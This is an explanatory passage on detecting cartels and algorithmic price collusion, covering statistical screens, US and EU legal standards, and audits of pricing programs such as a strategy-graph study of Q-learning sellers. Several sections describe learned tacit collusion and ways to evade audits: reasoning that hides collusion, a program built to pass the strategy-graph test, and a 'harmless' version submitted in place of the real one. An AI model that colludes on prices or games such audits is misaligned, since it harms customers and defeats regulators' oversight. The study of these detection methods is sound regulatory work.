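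The fourth producer, NPC, contested the case before the Competition Tribunal and won, and an appeal court upheld the decision. The Tribunal accepted that NPC might have attracted justified suspicion because its manager had been in and out of the Port Shepstone meeting. But NPC had stayed out of the price war because it was already selling all it could make, almost entirely in one region. It also later took steps to expand, which a cartel that divided the market by capacity is unlikely to have welcomed. It would have been hard to distinguish NPC from the other three producers by screening cement prices alone.

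In such a case, the later evidence must raise the odds of a cartel far more than the screen does. In the example where 1 percent of markets have a cartel, a flagged market has about a 5 percent chance of having one, or odds of 1 to 19. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the remaining evidence must be about 360 times as likely to turn up in a market with a cartel as in one without. A second independent screen multiplies the odds by only 5.25. A participant's account of the meeting, backed by documents, might well multiply them by several hundred.

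### When economic evidence carries a case

The OECD concludes that a screen is rarely enough proof on its own. Authorities can open an investigation on weaker evidence than they need for a final decision. In most jurisdictions, they need direct evidence of coordination to prove that a cartel existed, and where cartels are crimes, they generally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Economic evidence can still support a case circumstantially, alongside signs that the firms communicated.

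The Mexican case against suppliers of insulin and intravenous solutions rested almost entirely on economic evidence, which is unusual. The firms took turns winning tenders at identical prices, their market shares converged, and their prices did not seem to follow costs. When a new competitor entered, prices fell and became more varied, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier prices having been competitive. Investigators usually have to wait for an outside shock like this. The authority fined four companies (Baxter, Eli Lilly, Fresenius and Pisa), and Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015.

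Even this finding relied on more than outcome data. The investigation began with a complaint from the buyer, and the authority also had evidence that the companies' representatives knew one another, traveled together and communicated. The case shows that a court will accept a strong economic argument as a large part of the proof, but not that a screen could have replaced the other evidence.

An authority that uses a statistical model as proof must also let the accused examine it. In 2013 the European Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT, relying on a different econometric model from the one it had shown the companies. The EU courts annulled the decision because UPS had not seen the final model. UPS needed to show only a slight chance that seeing it would have helped its defence. The OECD expects the same reasoning to apply to cartels. An authority that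 wants to keep a screen's method secret should therefore use the screen only to choose cases, not as evidence in court.

### Why parallel prices fall short in American courts

Private plaintiffs in the United States face this problem at the start of a lawsuit. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. To avoid dismissal, a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. An apartment shortage, for example, could lead every landlord in a city to raise rents by 8 percent in the same month, so renters alleging an agreement would need to show more than the increases.

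Plaintiffs usually cannot demand a company's internal documents until their complaint has survived this test. Plaintiffs who have only price data may therefore need some evidence of an agreement before they can get the documents that would prove one. Government agencies, however, can demand documents before they sue.

California has tried to make the first step easier. Since January 1, 2026, a complaint under the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law, has needed only to make a conspiracy plausible and does not have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), this makes it easier to bring a conspiracy claim based on parallel conduct, whether or not the case involves an algorithm.

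Lawyers differ on how much the new standard changes. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* calls it lower than *Twombly*'s, while Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, presents it as a clarification. *Twombly* also requires only plausibility, so the size of the change depends largely on how strictly judges had been applying it. Morgan Lewis adds that federal courts hearing California claims might not use the new standard. Even where it applies, a plaintiff who gets past the pleading stage must still prove that the companies agreed.

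### When nobody agreed to anything

Some cases about pricing software involve an ordinary conspiracy. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes two companies that sold posters on Amazon's British site, agreed not to undercut each other, and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Investigators could look for messages between the companies, as in any other cartel case.

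In a Lithuanian case, travel agencies used a shared booking system, E-Turas, whose operator capped the discounts they could offer. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies aware of the cap had taken part in the scheme. An agency could rebut this by publicly distancing itself from the scheme, by reporting the cap to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as proof that it had regularly given larger discounts, which its sales records could provide.

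If two programs have separately learned to keep prices high, there may be no messages to find and no one to confess. Leniency works because several people share a secret and each fears that another will report it first. A manager who only told a program to maximize profit has no such secret. A raid might still turn up the program, its logs, or an email in which someone noticed the high margins and decided to leave things alone. Investigators also cannot rely on an AI agent's written reasoning in place of a confession, because it need not reveal collusion, as Lee and Park found in 2026.

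The larger problem is that the conduct may be lawful. Harrington (2018) argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that software which chooses its pricing rules without human intervention does not violate the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies. Brambilla (2025) describes a similar gap in Article 101, the EU rule against anticompetitive agreements, in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*.

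Courts have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they saw no workable remedy. A judge cannot sensibly order a manager to ignore competitors' prices. This problem is smaller with pricing software, because a judge can order a company to remove an input or replace a pricing rule. The authority would still need to show which input or rule to change.

### Four proposals for regulators

Conjeaud and colleagues summarize the main proposals, including Harrington's, which would have authorities examine the code of pricing algorithms and test how they behave. The advantage is that an authority can observe an algorithm's response to a price cut, unlike a manager's intentions. The law would have to change, since a program that punishes price cuts is not illegal merely for doing so. The approach would also need good tests, because a program might respond differently to an artificial competitor than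 to its real one.

Hartline and colleagues propose a regret audit, which judges algorithms by the results they produce in actual use. The audit doesn't require interpreting the code or defining which strategies are collusive, but it needs far more sales than a landlord with 200 apartments could ever make.

The legal scholar Salil Mehra argued in 2016 for setting standards in advance instead of reacting to harm. Good standards would protect customers even where no screen could detect the problem. But regulators would have to know which designs are safe, and the research so far is mixed. Sellers that track their rivals' prices end up competing in some simulations and learn to collude in others.

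The competition law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke proposed in 2017 to restrict the data that algorithms may use and to reconsider how transparent markets should be. Simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues give their proposal some support, because programs that could see a rival's current price colluded even when they updated at different times.

Price transparency rules for gasoline have had mixed results. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. The rule was meant to help drivers compare prices, but most academic studies associate it with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes prices but doesn't require stations to change them together, and Conjeaud and colleagues cite evidence that its policy increased competition. A ban on using competitors' public prices could therefore take away something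 that helps customers. The case for restricting confidential data is stronger because customers cannot use it to shop around.

These proposals could work together. For example, a standard that forbids confidential inputs would be easy to state, but an authority would need records from the software to check whether anyone followed it.

### Registers and decision records

The easiest addition to outcome data would be a register of which firms use which pricing system, including the version and the dates. Economists studying German gasoline had no such register, so they had to infer from prices which stations had adopted the software.

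Harrington has designed a test that uses this kind of information. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* explains that if firms have agreed to adopt a third party's algorithm, its prices should be higher where more firms use it, and users should charge more on average than nonusers. Suppose hotels that use a program charge $101 in a city where two of ten hotels have it, and $118 in a city where eight do. The other hotels charge $100 in the first city and $109 in the second. These prices fit both predictions. Generally higher prices in the second city would not explain why users charge $9 more than nonusers there but only $1 more in the first.

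Better hotels might be more likely to buy the program, so the overseer should also compare each hotel's prices before and after it bought the program. Even then, the result would be economic evidence of an agreement, to use with other evidence.

A register should also record whether competitors share data. The French and German authorities distinguish between firms whose algorithms have similar code and firms whose algorithms draw on one another's data. Ten hotels could run identical programs on their own records or different programs on pooled data, so the name of the software would not show whether they share data.

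Decision records would show the inputs, the price the software recommended and the price the firm charged. If a landlord overrode most of the recommendations, the software is less likely to explain the landlord's high rents. If ten landlords accepted nearly all the recommendations and each gave the software confidential data, investigators would have a much stronger case and would know whom to question. These records also make the regret audit possible. But they cover only situations that arose, so if nobody cut prices, they may contain no response to a price cut.

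### Test queries and the strategy-graph study

Test queries can reveal how a program would respond in situations that never arose. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies an authority that can query frozen copies of two firms' programs but doesn't know costs, demand or the competitive price. For each combination of last round's prices, the authority learns what each program would charge next. It then draws a graph with a point for each combination and an arrow from each point to the combination that would follow. The arrows eventually lead to prices that repeat.

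Two firms that can each charge a low, middle or high price have nine possible price combinations. If their pricing programs compete, all nine might lead straight to both firms charging the low price. In one collusive arrangement, both firms normally charge the high price. After any departure, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price. The low-price combination serves as a punishment, and nearly every path back to the high price passes through it.

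| Feature of the graph | Competitive example | Collusive example |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that lead directly to the usual prices | 9 | 2 |
| Combinations whose path runs through the main bottleneck | 1 | 8 |
| Average steps to the usual prices | 0.89 | 1.67 |

The first row counts the usual prices themselves, since they lead back to themselves. The second counts the bottleneck itself.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn looked for these differences in 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. They used Calvano's simulated market with 15 possible prices, trained each pair for a million rounds, and varied how much future profit counted. They compared the graphs with the collusion index, which is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. The index averaged 0.20 when future profit counted least and rose to 0.65 when it counted most.

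Pairs that were more collusive had stronger bottlenecks (correlation +0.67), fewer direct routes to their usual prices (−0.67) and longer average routes (+0.57). In the group that weighted the future most heavily, the pattern was very clear among pairs with an index above 0.8. For the median pair, 223 of the 224 combinations outside the usual price pair were on paths through a single bottleneck.

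These correlations are useful but far too weak to judge a single pair reliably. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for only about 45 percent of the variation in the index. Among programs that gave the least weight to future profits, the bottleneck measure had almost no correlation with the index, though few of those pairs kept profits high, so there was little collusion to find.

When the researchers also matched 500 pairs of programs that had been trained with different partners, the average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. An authority that tested one firm's program against a standard artificial competitor could therefore clear a program that colludes with its actual rival. The authority needs the programs from all the firms concerned.

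The method cannot detect one kind of collusion. Two programs might keep prices high by threatening to charge low prices forever after any price cut. Most combinations of prices then lead permanently to low prices, so the main part of the graph looks competitive, while the high prices sit in a small separate part. Eschenbaum and Meylahn worked out all 101 possible equilibria of the three-price game. By their measure, 28 looked competitive, but in 27 of those such a threat protected a higher price. The Q-learning programs rarely learned to behave this way, but someone trying to evade the test could write a program that did.

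The study gives no cutoff for separating collusive from competitive programs and tests only two sellers at a time. The number of price combinations also grows quickly with more sellers and longer memory. Five sellers with 15 prices each have 759,375 combinations if their programs remember one round, and more than 570 billion if they remember two. Many real programs also keep learning, choose prices partly at random, or take account of stock and the weather. Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their measures as a screen to use alongside outcome data, since the graph does not show whether the usual price is high.

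Full access to the code and training data would help most where people wrote the important rules. For example, an inspector could find RealPage's alleged limit on how far recommendations could fall and ask who wanted it. A Q-learning program's code, by contrast, contains a formula for updating scores and nothing about punishing competitors. Its behavior depends on the scores it has learned, which are much easier to understand by querying the program than by reading them.

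### The law in late 2026

The EU has the clearest legal route for dealing with tacit collusion without proving an agreement. Article 102 of its founding treaty prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, and several companies can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on September 3, confirm that collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination. Four factors matter:

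- whether the firms can easily arrive at a common policy
- whether each can see if the others are following it
- whether a credible response deters them from departing from it
- whether competitors or customers could disrupt it

The guidelines note that algorithms can help with the first two factors, even in complex markets or markets where prices would otherwise be hard to observe. A footnote adds that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind. For the third factor, the Commission does not have to prove that anyone threatened or carried out retaliation. Test queries could help here, because they might show that retaliation would follow a price cut even if no firm had ever cut its price.

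The Commission says it has rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. Holding a dominant position is not illegal, so the Commission would have to prove an abuse as well as dominance. The guidelines cover only abuses that exclude competitors, such as selling below cost to drive out a rival, and firms that merely charge too much do not necessarily exclude anyone. The same test for dominance is relevant to cases about excessive prices, but there the authority would have to show that the price was excessive, which raises the problem of the competitive benchmark again.

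The rules on shared software are firmer. Under Commission guidance on agreements between competitors, a pricing tool that uses their commercially sensitive information may involve an unlawful exchange of information. British guidance is similar but says that feeding public data into an algorithm is legal. Japan's authority has considered a case in which a supplier coordinates its customers' prices without their knowledge. The supplier itself may be breaking the law if it provides the great majority of pricing algorithms in a market.

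*AB 325 and SB 763* (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith) contrasts New York's law on rental pricing algorithms with California's, which covers pricing algorithms generally. California prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price an algorithm recommends. Wilson Sonsini notes that such coercion can create liability even if the algorithm's users had no agreement, and Morgan Lewis notes that the law does not define coercion. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, so the definition would probably not cover two firms whose separate programs learned to keep prices high.

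Powers to obtain evidence vary just as much. Competition authorities can generally demand documents and data during an investigation. The CMA can also require certain large digital companies to run a specified test. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to their source code. None of these powers gives an authority routine access to every hotel's pricing program. The Commission needs reasonably serious indications of an infringement to inspect a company's premises in a competition case, and a good screen can help supply them.

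### Why an overseer with full access would still need outcomes

An overseer can often collect outcome data without the company's help or knowledge, which is an advantage over evidence from inside a system. Published bids and advertised rents are available even if a firm refuses to answer questions. The advantage is smaller when the useful data is private, as with an AI agent's purchases, but the overseer can sometimes get it from shops or banks instead of the agent's supplier.

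Outcome data also covers every system in a market at once, including unregistered ones. If 2,000 pricing programs are in use and an authority has the staff to test only 20 thoroughly in a year, a review of market prices could help it choose which 20. The review could also reveal harm that arises only when many programs interact. Outcome data can help the authority estimate how much customers lost, which it needs to know to set compensation but cannot learn from the code.

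Perhaps the best use of outcome data is to check what companies report. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced pollution during it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found some of the cars far above the legal limit. A company could similarly give an authority a harmless version of its pricing program. If the authority knows what information the program uses, it can calculate what that version would have charged on past days and compare those prices with the ones customers saw. A large mismatch would show that the authority had tested the wrong program or lacked some of its inputs, but it would not prove collusion.
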